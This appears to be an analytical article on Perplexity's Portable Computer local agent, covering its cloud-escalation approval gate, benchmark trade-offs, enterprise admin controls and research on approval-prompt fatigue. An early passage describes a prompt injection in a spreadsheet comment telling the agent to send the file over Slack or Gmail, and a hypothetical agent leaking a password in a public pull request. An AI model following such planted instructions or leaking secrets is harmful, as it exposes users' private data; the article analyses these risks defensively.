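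The risk is greater when a service makes data public. Nvidia gives the example of an agent that finds out-of-date documentation in a GitHub repository, corrects it and opens a pull request to propose the change. Anyone can read a pull request in a public repository, so if the agent included a password from a local settings file in the corrected documentation, strangers could copy it before the owner noticed.

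An attacker could also use a connector. The startup's file might have a comments column that anyone who signs up can fill in. A comment could contain a prompt injection telling the agent to attach the full file to the Slack message, or to email it to an outside address if Gmail is connected. The sandbox might not help, because the connection to Slack or Gmail is authorised. An approval request that showed the message, its attachments and its recipient would give the founder a chance to catch the attack. Connecting only the services a task needs would also limit the risk, since an agent without access to Gmail cannot use it to email the file.

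It is also unclear whether the Slack message goes directly from the founder's machine to Slack or passes through Perplexity's servers. gmagazine's account suggests a direct connection, but Perplexity might still manage the sign-in and store the credentials for the user's accounts.

### Testing closed software from the outside

Since Perplexity has not published the code, outsiders cannot settle these questions by reading it. Zeeb, whose employer sells an open-source rival, sums up the objection as "Closed source means trust, not verification". (Perplexity later released a sandbox as open source, but that cannot reveal how the permission gate works.)

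Zeeb's summary is too pessimistic about testing, however. A cloud agent does its work on servers that outsiders cannot inspect, whereas Portable Computer runs on a machine that its owner controls. The owner can record every connection it makes. A tester could put a unique made-up phrase in each private file, give the agent a variety of tasks and search the outgoing traffic for those phrases. A thorough test would check at least the following:

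- whether anything from the files leaves when the user refuses an escalation, or before the user has answered
- whether the text sent after an approval matches the text on the screen
- what the software sends to Perplexity during a purely local task, and when it is idle
- whether commands in the sandbox can read files outside the task's folder or reach an unapproved server
- whether tools really stop working when the sandbox is missing
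- whether connectors ask before they write, and which servers their messages pass through
- how often the classifier misses personal information in realistic documents

Applications normally encrypt their traffic, so a simple recording of it shows which server received data, when and how much, but not the contents. Testers can often decrypt the traffic by routing it through their own program, unless the application refuses to connect that way. Even if they can't read the contents, a large upload during a supposedly local task would be suspicious.

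Testing for prompt injection takes many trials, because a model may ignore a planted instruction nine times and follow it the tenth. An agent that follows a particular instruction 3% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Attackers can also reword their instructions, so a good result against one set of attacks is weak evidence about the next.

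The launch coverage contains no test of this kind. HotHardware, one of the more technical outlets to cover the product, had not yet tried it when it published its article. A test could not show what Perplexity does with text after receiving it. Only the company or an auditor with access to its servers could establish that. The test's results would also apply only to the version tested. Portable Computer installs through Linux's standard package system, which can also deliver updates, and an update could change the gate or the sandbox without visibly changing the app.

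## What a user gives up by refusing the cloud

A user who refuses every escalation keeps private text on the machine but is limited to what a 27-billion-parameter model can do alone. That is sometimes enough, as it was for the investor's fees in the launch demonstration, but the agent may fail on harder tasks. Perplexity's own test results, published with the launch, give a fair idea of how much capability a user loses by refusing.

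### With and without a cloud adviser

The most informative test used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. The tasks range from training models to system administration. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* describes each one as a folder with an instruction, a test script and a container (an isolated software environment in which the agent works). In an example from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), the agent must train a text classifier on a folder of Yelp reviews. The classifier must be smaller than 150 megabytes and at least 62% accurate on reviews the agent has never seen. The agent gets no partial credit if the classifier misses either target.

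Version 2.1 fixed 28 tasks from the previous version, according to Terminal-Bench (2026). The instructions for one of them called for a query in one database language, but its tests checked for another. Each task can now be solved by at least one of the agents the maintainers tried, so a low score reflects the agent's ability rather than broken tasks.

Perplexity tried three set-ups, and gmagazine reports the results:

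| Set-up | Tasks solved | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 59.6% | Close to zero |
| Local model with a cloud adviser | 73.0% | About $0.415 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 82.4% | About $0.65 |

The local model was Qwen 3.8 27B, and the adviser was Claude Opus 5, a frontier model from Anthropic. A run is one attempt at one task. The near-zero cost of the first set-up excludes electricity and the price of the machine.

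Without the adviser, the local model scores 13.4 percentage points lower, a difference of about 12 of the 89 tasks. The local model alone trails Opus 5 by 22.8 points, so the adviser closes about 59% of the gap at about 64% of the cloud model's cost. Over 100 tasks, using the adviser solves 13.4 more for $41.50, or about $3.10 per extra task.

Opus 5 working alone would solve 22.8 more tasks than the local model for $65, or about $2.85 per additional task. The adviser therefore costs slightly more per additional task than handing over the whole job. Its advantage is that the cloud model receives only extracts of what the agent reads.

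Cheaper cloud models further weaken the financial case for a local agent. Vals AI, which runs the same benchmark with a different harness, got similar scores for the two models working alone, 58.43% for Qwen and 84.64% for Opus 5. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved 79.03% of the tasks at $0.05 per task, which beats the combination of Qwen and Opus 5 at about an eighth of the cost. Someone willing to upload the files would do better to use a cheap cloud model for everything, so the reason to use a local agent for work like this is privacy.

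What a user gives up for that privacy also changes as new models come out. By 1 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 87.64% in Vals AI's tests, at $0.50 a task, so a user who stayed with Qwen alone was giving up about 29 points. Vals AI has since replaced the benchmark with a newer version, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

### How a local model calls an adviser

In Perplexity's test, the local model did the work and called Opus 5 for the harder parts. The launch reports do not give the number of calls or what prompted them, but Anthropic sells a very similar arrangement for its own models and has documented it in detail.

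In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), a smaller model runs the task from start to finish. When it reaches a decision it can't reasonably solve, it queries a larger model, which returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. On the Yelp task, the smaller model might look through the reviews, query the larger model for settings that would keep the classifier under 150 megabytes, then train it. If the accuracy stuck at 60%, it might query the larger model again.

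Anthropic's technical guide, *Advisor tool*, recommends that the smaller model make its first call early, after it has looked at a few files but before it has settled on an approach. On difficult tasks, it recommends another call near the end, once the model has written its files and tested them. Its target for coding is two or three calls per task. If Portable Computer follows a similar pattern, the user would get two or three requests in one task, and the first could arrive before anything had gone wrong.

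Small models tend to ask for help too rarely. When Anthropic added a short reminder to ask for its smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of tasks solved rose by about 7 percentage points. The same reminder made no measurable difference to the mid-sized Sonnet models and slightly lowered the scores of the larger Opus models. Perplexity trained its local model to finish as much as possible on the device, so the model will fail some tasks that it would have completed if it had asked to use the cloud.

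How much an adviser adds depends heavily on the task and the model it advises. With Opus 4.6 as adviser, Haiku's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, rose from 19.7% to 41.2%. Sonnet gained only 2.7 points on a set of programming problems. Perplexity's 13.4-point gain falls between the two and might not carry over to tax forms or contracts.

Anthropic's adviser also receives the full transcript, including the result of every tool the smaller model has used. With the investor's folder, that would mean the text of every form the agent had opened. Portable Computer's adviser gets only extracts, but it is unclear how long they were in Perplexity's test. The adviser cost $0.415, nearly two-thirds as much as having Opus 5 do the entire task, which suggests that the extracts were not short or that there were many of them. In Anthropic's version, the advice is usually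 400 to 700 tokens long. If Perplexity's adviser was similarly brief, most of the $0.415 must have paid for the text it read and for its own reasoning.

The benchmark's files are not private, so Perplexity had no reason to limit how much of them it shared with the adviser. A user who approves only narrow extracts may get less help from the adviser than Perplexity did in the test.

### Office work and the design of the harness

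Perplexity's Local Knowledge Work Bench, which has 53 tasks in deep research, financial analysis and document creation, is closer to what most Portable Computer users will do than training classifiers is. On a DGX Spark, Portable Computer scored 82.6% with Qwen 3.8 27B. Two open-source harnesses, Pi and Hermes, scored 77.6% and 74.0% with the same model. PPLX 27B, Perplexity's further-trained version of Qwen, raised Portable Computer's score to 85.4%.

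The choice of harness thus changed the score by between 5 and 8.6 points, and a user keeps that benefit without sending anything to a cloud model. The extra training made a smaller difference of 2.8 points, or about one and a half tasks out of 53. TechSpot reports that PPLX 27B also used about 30% more tokens than Qwen (678,000 versus 520,000).

Neither TechSpot nor gmagazine gives a cloud model's score on these tasks, so the loss from refusing an adviser is unknown. With Qwen, which scored 82.6%, the loss cannot exceed 17.4 points. Hazy Research, a Stanford group that builds local AI software, judged in *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (May 2026) that local software could already answer most of the queries people send to personal agents.

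The harness helps because most harnesses suit much larger models. According to Nuñez's summary of Perplexity's research paper, general-purpose harnesses are designed for a frontier model that can absorb very long contexts, choose among many tools and plan far ahead. Small models do all three badly. Qwen starts to struggle at about 100,000 tokens, counting everything in the message, including the instructions, tool descriptions, documents and record of earlier steps.

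Suppose a harness describes 150 connector functions to the model at 300 tokens each. Those descriptions take up 45,000 tokens, nearly half of the usable space, before the agent opens the first Form 1099. That leaves room for fewer statements, and the model has to pick the right function from a list of 150.

To save space, Portable Computer's harness starts with short general instructions and a small set of core tools. More specialised instructions come in "skills", which are packages of files that the harness loads when a task needs them and removes afterwards. Deutscher lists online research, data science and coding as the main subjects of the first skills. With the tax folder, the harness could load the data science skill while the agent adds up the fees and drop it before the agent writes the report. The compact versions of the Gmail and GitHub connectors also save space, as does the automatic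 summarising of older text.

On BrowseComp, Portable Computer scored 66.7%, against 50.2% for Pi and 43.9% for Hermes. It also took 51% less time and used 70% fewer tokens than Pi, which fits the idea that a shorter context helps a small model. Its largest lead was on ParseBench-100, a test of understanding visual documents, where it scored 65.1%, against 34.6% for Hermes and 13.9% for Pi. Short instructions alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Perplexity's harness probably also has better tools for reading documents, which would help a lot with a folder of scanned statements.

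Refusing a search is different from refusing a frontier model, because an agent cannot find the obscure facts BrowseComp asks for without searching the web. By most accounts, Portable Computer asks before it searches. A user who refused every request would lose nearly all of that 66.7% and much of the agent's value for deep research. It makes sense for most people to approve harmless searches readily and save careful reading for requests that contain their documents.

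### The wait for a local answer

Refusing the cloud also makes the agent slower. According to HotHardware, a model like Qwen 3.8 27B generates about 12 tokens a second on the DGX Spark, because it uses all its parameters to produce each token. If the agent needs 20,000 tokens of reasoning and text to finish the report on fees, that takes about 28 minutes.

Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the Nvidia model that Perplexity promised to add, uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. At HotHardware's figure of 60 tokens a second, the same report would take less than six minutes. But Nemotron solved only 10.86% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in Vals AI's tests, about 48 points below Qwen. Perplexity's harness may improve on that, and office work may suit the model better than terminal work. Still, a user who chooses Nemotron for its speed should expect it to get stuck on many more steps,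 and so to request the cloud or fail more often.

### Why a user under pressure would approve

No account of Perplexity's tests mentions a person approving the escalations, and benchmarks of this kind normally run unattended. The standard agent for Terminal-Bench "will never ask for user input during task execution", according to Harbor's *Terminus-2*. Vals AI also runs the tasks against a time limit, which a person could easily use up by reading a long extract. Perplexity's scores therefore do not measure use with approval prompts. The 73.0% is the score of an agent that gets help whenever it asks, as if the user immediately approved every request.

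The 59.6% score comes from an agent that had no adviser to ask, so it does not exactly represent a user who always refuses. An agent that plans on consulting an adviser might do worse when the user refuses, for instance if it skips the step or stops.

The hardest steps are the most likely to prompt a request to use the cloud, so the request tends to come when it is hardest to decide carefully. By then the investor may have waited half an hour for the report, and refusing could waste that time. Approving costs perhaps 40 cents. It also discloses information, but any consequences will come later and may never be traced to this decision. If the accountant needs the report by five o'clock, the investor has a strong reason to approve.

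Hard steps also tend to need more material. The question about which lots to sell requires dates, costs and holdings from several statements, while an easy question might require one figure. The requests a user most wants to approve may therefore include the longest extracts, which take the most time to check.

The Terminal-Bench figures give a rough idea of how much approving a request helps. The local model alone fails about 40 tasks in 100, and with the adviser it still fails 27. If it asked for help on every task, approving would raise the chance of success by about 13 percentage points on average. If it asked only on the 40 tasks it would otherwise fail, approving would raise the chance from zero to about one in three. That is a strong incentive for someone with a deadline, but the investor could approve the broad extract, send 30 pages of financial records to the cloud, and still get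 a selling plan that doesn't work.

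## The analysts' objections at launch and Perplexity's reply

The investor with the tax folder is deciding about their own records. Suppose the investor gives the folder to an accountant who uses Portable Computer at a firm with 40 staff. The agent gets stuck on the same question about which lots to sell and asks to use the cloud. The accountant is under the same pressure to approve, but the records belong to a client and the firm is responsible for them. With some exceptions, American law makes it a crime for a paid tax preparer to knowingly or recklessly disclose a client's return information without permission. The firm may also have promised the client stricter confidentiality than the law requires.

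Computerworld's August 2026 article on Perplexity's on-device agent included objections from Aman Mahapatra of the technology consultancy Tribeca Softtech and Justin Greis, chief executive of the consulting firm Acceligence. Their objections concern what a company needs, which can differ from what its employees want.

### Consent and control

Mahapatra objected that a user can consent to a transfer while the company's administrators have no sure way to forbid it. The user's consent decides only one request, whereas control means the company can set a limit beforehand, such as an administrator rule that the software always enforces and the user cannot override.

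The permission gate gives the user a chance to consent. Quijano wrote after the briefing that users get "full control over how much they run locally", which is good for the investor. At the accounting firm, however, each of the 40 people can decide whether to send clients' records to the cloud, and the firm may have no control over those decisions.

A company can write a policy, train employees to follow it and discipline those who don't, but the policy works only if every employee remembers it, understands it and applies it correctly under pressure. A rule set by an administrator would work even if an employee forgot the policy.

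Perplexity already offered such rules in other products. In its Comet browser, a company can restrict what the AI does on particular websites. An employee who wants more access has to ask the company's administrator, and Perplexity's *My organization has restricted Comet* says Perplexity cannot override the company's settings. Administrators can also stop ordinary members from attaching files to their conversations with Perplexity's AI, according to Perplexity's *Enterprise organization permissions*.

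Portable Computer is meant to keep files private, but it could weaken a company's control over its documents if the attachment rule doesn't cover escalations. Nothing in the documentation indicates that it does. Suppose the accounting firm has turned attachments off to keep client documents away from Perplexity's servers. An accountant couldn't upload a 1099, but could open it in Portable Computer, ask about it and approve an escalation that contains its full text.

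Greis asked for something stronger. In his view, a company needs the power to stop the agent from asking at all.

A company could get the control Mahapatra wants without this. The agent could still show the request, and the software could refuse to send the text even if the employee approved it. That would protect the data, but the prompt would be strange, because an approve button suggests that approving is allowed. An accountant who sees it on a company machine, in software the company pays for, could reasonably assume that the firm has agreed to such transfers.

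Without an enforced block, an employee can approve any request by mistake. Suppose each of the firm's 40 employees gets five requests a week about records that must not leave the machine, or about 10,000 requests in a 50-week working year. If the staff correctly refuse 499 out of 500, which would be remarkably careful, the firm still has 20 forbidden transfers a year. Better training might halve that number, while a block that kept the agent from asking would eliminate transfers by this route.

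Greis's demand has a drawback, though. If a company suppresses the requests and the agent carries on, the accountant never learns that the local model flagged a step as too hard. The agent would need to note this in its report, as after a refusal.

### Perplexity's reply

Beejoli Shah replied for Perplexity with three points:

- Text in a local document cannot authorise an escalation or override the product's controls.
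- Nobody can approve an escalation until escalation has been switched on.
- Each approval covers one action.

The first point addresses prompt injection and fits a design in which the harness, not the local model, holds the text back until the user responds. Perplexity has not published the code, so the point remains the company's description of its own product.

The second point confirms what Zeeb wrote, that escalation is opt-in. This matters more to a company than to an individual, because an administrator could in principle control a switch. The third point matches the launch reports, although "one action" is no more precise than "one step".

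Shah's three points describe limits on the agent and the documents it reads, but Mahapatra and Greis were asking for limits on the employee. Even if all three points are true, an employee could still turn escalation on, read a request about a client's records and approve it against the firm's policy. The usefulness of the reply therefore depends on whether the problem comes from the agent, a document or the employee.

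### An employee who approves carelessly

With escalation switched on and six returns to finish by the evening, the accountant might approve a request without reading it. If the outbound context is the broad version, that approval would send the client's full brokerage statement and 1099s to the cloud.

The third point helps somewhat here, because the careless approval releases only one extract and the agent has to ask again before it sends anything about the next client. A single approval for the whole day would have exposed all six. Some users of other agents choose blanket approval. Alpert (2025), a software engineer, is uneasy about people who let coding agents run any command without asking, but admits to usually approving when an agent asks about a specific command. Alpert was writing about commands, not uploads, but the temptation is similar.

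Approving each action separately makes each mistake smaller but creates more chances to make one. If each of the six returns leads to three requests, the accountant must make 18 decisions that day, and research on prompt fatigue suggests the eighteenth may get less attention than the first. The classifier may flag the client's name and taxpayer number, but under the more likely account of how it works, the accountant can still approve the transfer.

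The switch prevents the mistake only while escalation is off. If the accountant controls the switch, the firm relies on the same person both to keep escalation off and to avoid the mistake when it is on. Someone who turned it on in March to research a tax threshold may well have forgotten about it by April.

What Shah describes thus limits the damage from a careless approval but does not prevent one. That might be acceptable for a company with ordinary business records. Companies accept a similar risk with email, since an employee can send an attachment to the wrong person, though many reduce it with software that checks outgoing email for confidential material.

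### A document that leads to an unnecessary request

Shah's first point is about who can approve a request. A document cannot approve one, but it can influence what the agent requests, because the local model chooses its next step based on everything it has read.

This can happen without any bad intent. Suppose the client's folder contains a fund company's leaflet that advises readers to get expert help before selling. The local model could have worked out the sale by itself, but after reading the leaflet it requests an escalation to a stronger model. The leaflet didn't approve the request or override any control, but without it the accountant would never have seen the request.

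A document could influence whether the model makes a request, how urgent the need seems, and perhaps which passages go into the outbound context. If the prompt includes an explanation written by the local model, the document could influence that as well. Only the user can approve the request, but someone else's text may have helped to frame it, so approval is a safeguard only if the user reads the request first.

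If gmagazine is right that the prompt includes the exact text, the accountant can ignore the model's reasons and judge the text itself. An attentive reader could notice that a page of account details doesn't fit a general question about tax rules.

The destination also limits the harm of an unnecessary escalation. The client's records go to a cloud model or service that Perplexity offers, so Perplexity and perhaps the model's developer receive them, but whoever wrote the document does not. This is much less serious than theft, though the client still did not agree to the disclosure.

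Shah's second point is stronger here than it was for the careless employee. If escalation is off and a document cannot turn it on, the model's judgement about needing help has no effect, however the document has influenced it. An administrator rule would offer the same protection and also stop the employee from turning escalation on. When escalation is on, protection depends on the user's attention, so the danger is greatest when the user carelessly approves an unnecessary request.

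### A firm whose contracts forbid any transfer

Suppose one client, a family with a large private business, has a contract that forbids its records from leaving the firm's own machines. A transfer would breach the contract even if the accountant read every line and decided sensibly, because only the client can waive the clause.

Most of the product's safeguards don't help in this case. The classifier looks for personal information, but the contract also covers the business's sales figures. Requiring approval for each action limits each approval to one breach, but one may be enough to lose the client. Promises about what happens to the text after it arrives don't help either, because the contract forbids any transfer. For example, Perplexity's *Enterprise Security Hub Settings* explains that administrators can turn on an incognito mode for all users, in which Perplexity keeps conversations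 and their attachments for only 24 hours.

The switch could solve the problem if it stayed off, as it probably would at a firm with one careful owner and no staff. A firm with 40 employees needs to know that nobody can turn it on, and it may have to prove this to the client. If the client's auditor asks how the firm prevents transfers, a locked setting will be a more satisfying answer than a memo asking staff to leave the switch alone.

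A firm-wide switch might still be a poor fit, because the accountant may have 30 other clients who would allow an escalation if it saved them money. The firm would want to forbid escalation for one client's folder and allow it, with approval, for the rest. None of the launch reports describes such a setting. The firm could keep the restricted client's work on a separate machine, but would have to buy a second DGX Spark or a similar computer.

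Mahapatra and Greis are most clearly right in this case. The firm needs a guarantee, but Shah's three points offer only a well-designed request for permission. Without an administrator rule, the firm would have to block the machine's access to Perplexity's cloud services by other means, or keep the client's records out of Portable Computer altogether and lose the use of a local agent on the files that most needed one.

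### Who controlled the switch on Enterprise plans

Perplexity sold Portable Computer to organisations from the first day, but Shah's second point doesn't specify who turns escalation on. It could be each employee, an administrator for everyone, or an employee within an administrator's limits. Neither the launch reports nor Perplexity's help pages covered this in August.

Morales's *Introduction to Organization Admins* tells Perplexity's business customers that administrators have "comprehensive control over their organization's security, collaboration, and access". Morales's *Computer for Enterprise* gives the details, but in June 2026 it covered only the cloud version of Computer. The table lists the settings from Perplexity's help pages that come closest to what the analysts wanted. Perplexity had not documented that these settings applied to Portable Computer, so the right-hand column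 is an estimate of what each would do if it did.

| What an administrator could do | Likely effect on cloud escalation |
|---|---|
| Turn Computer off for everyone, or allow it only for chosen members | Would stop escalation, but probably by removing the local agent too |
| Restrict which AI models the organisation can use | Could stop escalation to the excluded models, though perhaps not web searches |
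| Turn off connectors such as Gmail and Slack | None, since an escalation doesn't use a connector |
| Stop members from attaching files | Unclear, since an escalation sends text without the user attaching a file |
| Cap the credits each employee can use | Might stop paid escalations once an employee reached the cap |
| Set how long Perplexity keeps data | None on the transfer itself |
| Read a log of tasks, connector use and credits | Could reveal an escalation afterwards |

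The restriction on models looks the most promising, because a firm that could exclude every cloud model and still let its staff use the local one would have most of what Mahapatra wanted. But the setting was made for a product in which every model ran in the cloud, and an administrator couldn't tell from the help page whether it would apply to Portable Computer. The credit cap is a weaker substitute because it is meant to control spending. It would block transfers only after the budget ran out, which is not much use to a firm that wanted to block all of them.

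Another weakness was that these settings apply only to people who sign in with the organisation's account, while Portable Computer was also available to individual subscribers. An accountant whose firm blocked escalation might be able to install the software under a personal account on the same workstation. To prevent that, the firm would need to control the machine as well as its Perplexity plan.

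Computer was also on by default for every member of an organisation, unless an administrator changed the setting. If Perplexity had treated Portable Computer the same way, employees could have started using it before anyone responsible for security had considered it. Perplexity was more cautious a week later with Hybrid Compute on the Mac. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) reported that the company offered it to enterprise customers that opted in. Opting in gives a company some control, but it may do little to limit what individual employees can then do.

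Other companies have separated these decisions more clearly. Anthropic's agent for office work, Cowork, has one setting for whether an organisation's staff can use it and another for whether its sessions can run in the cloud, according to Anthropic's *Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans*. The comparison is imperfect because Cowork relies on Anthropic's cloud models even when a session runs on the user's computer, so a company could not use the second setting to keep text away from the model. Still, the two settings let a company allow Cowork while forbidding cloud sessions.

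The evidence supports a limited version of Mahapatra's objection. Perplexity had administrator rules for related products, and some of those rules might have worked on Portable Computer. But in August a company could not find a documented setting that turned cloud escalation off and kept it off, so a careful firm with restricted records had good reason to wait.

### When the user owns the data

The analysts' objections are much weaker for someone using their own machine. The investor owns the tax forms, bears the consequences of disclosing them and benefits from the advice. The investor has no administrator to overrule them and no employer whose interests differ from theirs. An investor who wants the agent to stop asking can leave escalation off, which gives an individual the power that Greis wanted for companies.

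Both launch demonstrations that Nuñez describes fit this pattern, since a startup founder, like the investor, usually has the authority to decide what happens to the data. If Kupp had played a bank employee, the audience might have asked sooner who else needed to agree.

For people like the investor, a request for each step is arguably better than a fixed rule. The same person may want to keep a medical letter at home, send a list of fund purchases to a cloud model, and search the web freely for tax rates. Writing rules for these cases in advance would be tedious, and the rules would sometimes be wrong. Tom's Guide describes local agents as giving users "another way to decide what leaves their machine and when", and users can make a better-informed decision with the text on the screen than in a settings menu months earlier. Perplexity kept this arrangement in the local mode it brought to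 the Mac in October, which sends data to the cloud only with the user's approval, according to Voorhees in *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents*.

The user doesn't always own the data, even at home. The investor's email contains messages from friends who never agreed to share them with Perplexity. A therapist in private practice owns the computer and answers to no administrator, but has a duty to patients much like the accounting firm's duty to its clients. Conversely, an employee at a small design studio may have the owner's permission to send anything to the cloud. Whoever approves the transfer needs the authority to make that decision, and a person using a home computer is more likely to have it, but not certain to.

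The gate also helps companies, because many of them would not otherwise use a perfectly locked agent. An accountant without Portable Computer might paste a client's statement into an ordinary chatbot, which would send all of it to a server without asking. An agent that does most of the work on the machine and asks before each transfer would disclose less. If a client's contract forbids any transfer, the firm would still need to prevent the accountant from approving one.

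## How well approval prompts protect people

Even if the permission gate holds back all data until the user responds, it can still fail if the user clicks "approve" without reading. There is no known study of how people respond to Portable Computer's own prompt, but researchers have studied similar requests in browsers, on phones and, more recently, in AI agents. Results ranged from people heeding more than nine in ten warnings to missing almost nine in ten, depending on the prompt and the situation.

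### Browser warnings and phone permissions

In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions, such as access to text messages, before installing it. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 install apps in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions, and 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know that the permissions existed. When the survey showed each person three permissions and asked what they allowed an app to do, only 3% got all three right. But one in five of the laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion when the permissions had made them cancel an installation.

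Those lists described what an app could do, which is hard to judge in the abstract. A request to send a particular page of a brokerage statement should be easier to understand, if the user looks at it.

People pay much more attention to some warnings than to others. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Firefox users ignored 7.2% of warnings about sites that spread malicious software. When the warning was that the browser could not verify a site's identity, Firefox users ignored 33.0% and Chrome users ignored 70.2%.

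False alarms are one likely reason for the high figure. The warnings about malicious software were nearly always right, whereas a legitimate but badly configured site can trigger an identity warning. Repetition may also have contributed. Firefox normally remembered a user's decision to trust a site, but Chrome asked on every visit, and Akhawe and Felt suspected that Chrome users had grown tired of the warnings. They couldn't confirm this, and some of the gap between the browsers comes from counting repeat visits. Someone who leaves one suspect site but visits another nine times would ignore one of two warnings in Firefox and nine of ten in Chrome. As in Chrome, an approval in Portable Computer never carries over to the next request.

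Technical skill did not reliably protect people. Linux users ignored 34.8% of Firefox's warnings about phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, while Windows users ignored 8.9%. Chrome's warnings about malicious software showed the opposite pattern. Portable Computer ran only on Linux at launch, so its first users may have felt confident enough to click through its prompts.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), measured how repeated warnings change people's behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students installed three apps each weekday from an unfamiliar app store, which showed a list of permissions before every download. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that asked for any of four permissions, such as permission to sell their browsing data, and had tested them on the list, so the students knew which apps to reject.

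At the start, the students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing appearance rejected 76%. Psychologists call this decline habituation, a weaker response to something a person has seen many times. A day without warnings restored some of the students' caution, but the overall decline continued.

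The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, while the accountant with six returns to finish might see 18. The earlier accounting firm example assumed that staff would correctly refuse 499 out of 500 forbidden requests, so 20 out of 10,000 would get through each year. At the students' initial rate of 87%, 1,300 would get through, and at 55%, 4,500 would. An accountant with a career to lose would probably be more careful than a student trying out free apps, but 499 out of 500 looks very optimistic.

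### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

An agent can generate far more approval requests than an app store. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asked by default before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

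Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work. This suggests that people engage more with a description of the whole job than with one command after another, though the comparison is rough because someone may reject a plan just to improve it.

Many users turn off approval prompts. About 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weak review by the user was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed all actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough. For instance,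 a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run.

Perplexity says Portable Computer has no blanket approval. A user tired of the requests can turn escalation off, which is safe, or keep clicking "approve", which has much the same effect as a blanket approval. Perplexity would learn little about users' trust from those clicks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

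### Whether people notice a harmful request

Anthropic tested how well approval prompts protect people by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

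Getting used to the prompts clearly made the testers worse at catching dangerous commands, but they missed five out of six even near the start. Asking less often might therefore not be enough to make people read the prompts.

An accountant might do better than 13.6%, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. A client's name is also easier to recognise than a dangerous command. And Anthropic published its result in support of a feature that replaces most prompts, although the experiment seems well designed.

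*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people who didn't work in software as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, mostly emails, calendar entries and travel bookings. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven, far better than the testers managed. But about a third let the agent read the bank transactions, and the same share let it read private messages. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each request. Many may have approved the bank request because it sounded helpful, and a request to send an investor's brokerage statement would sound helpful too.

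Another 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, mostly because they approved the others when asked. Yan added some people to this group without random assignment, so the exact difference is uncertain. Still, people seem to prefer deciding case by case, even for private data, where only 10 of the 35 chose "never". If Portable Computer offered a rule for each folder, many users might set it to "ask" and be no better protected than before.

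### Asking less often

Developers have responded to these problems mainly by reducing the number of requests. Anthropic found that a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because the agent could work freely within fixed limits. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company now argues for such limits on files, networks and programs, rather than relying solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

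In August, Anthropic also made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. A classifier reviews the riskier actions and blocks any that seem dangerous or go beyond the user's request. It blocked 89% of the commands that the testers had seen. But in March, an earlier version missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone too far, and Anthropic conceded that someone who already checked every action carefully might be worse off with it.

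This approach would be hard to copy for cloud escalation. A classifier can detect that nobody asked the agent to delete a database, but it can't determine whether the investor minds showing an $80,000 holding to a cloud model, because two investors with identical statements could reasonably give different answers.

Portable Computer calls an adviser perhaps two or three times per task, so it should ask for approval less often than an agent that needs it for every command. But web searches could add many more requests, most of them harmless. An investor who has just approved ten searches for tax rates could easily approve an eleventh request without noticing that it contains a full brokerage statement.

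Vance and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments. In one, only 14% of participants immediately noticed that the text of a familiar dialog had changed. In the other, people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different. Users could much more easily approve searches quickly and still read document requests carefully if the two kinds of request looked different. There is no public information on whether they do in Portable Computer.

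Chrome's quieter permission prompt is a possible model for the harmless requests. In *Don't Interrupt Me* (2024), Uppal, Paicu and colleagues report that it reduced unwanted interruptions and barely changed how often people granted access. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how 303 people responded when an agent misled them, is a better guide for requests that contain documents. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and are easy to check.

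### What happens if the user does nothing

A safe default protects people who pay no attention to prompts. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach, 2024) studied permission prompts on more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome over 28 days. In these prompts, a website asks to send notifications or to use the computer's location, microphone or camera. Users ignored 42.7% of them, dismissed 33.9%, allowed 14.6% and denied 8.8%. Since a website gets no access until the user allows it, people who ignored the prompt were as safe during that visit as people who read it and refused.

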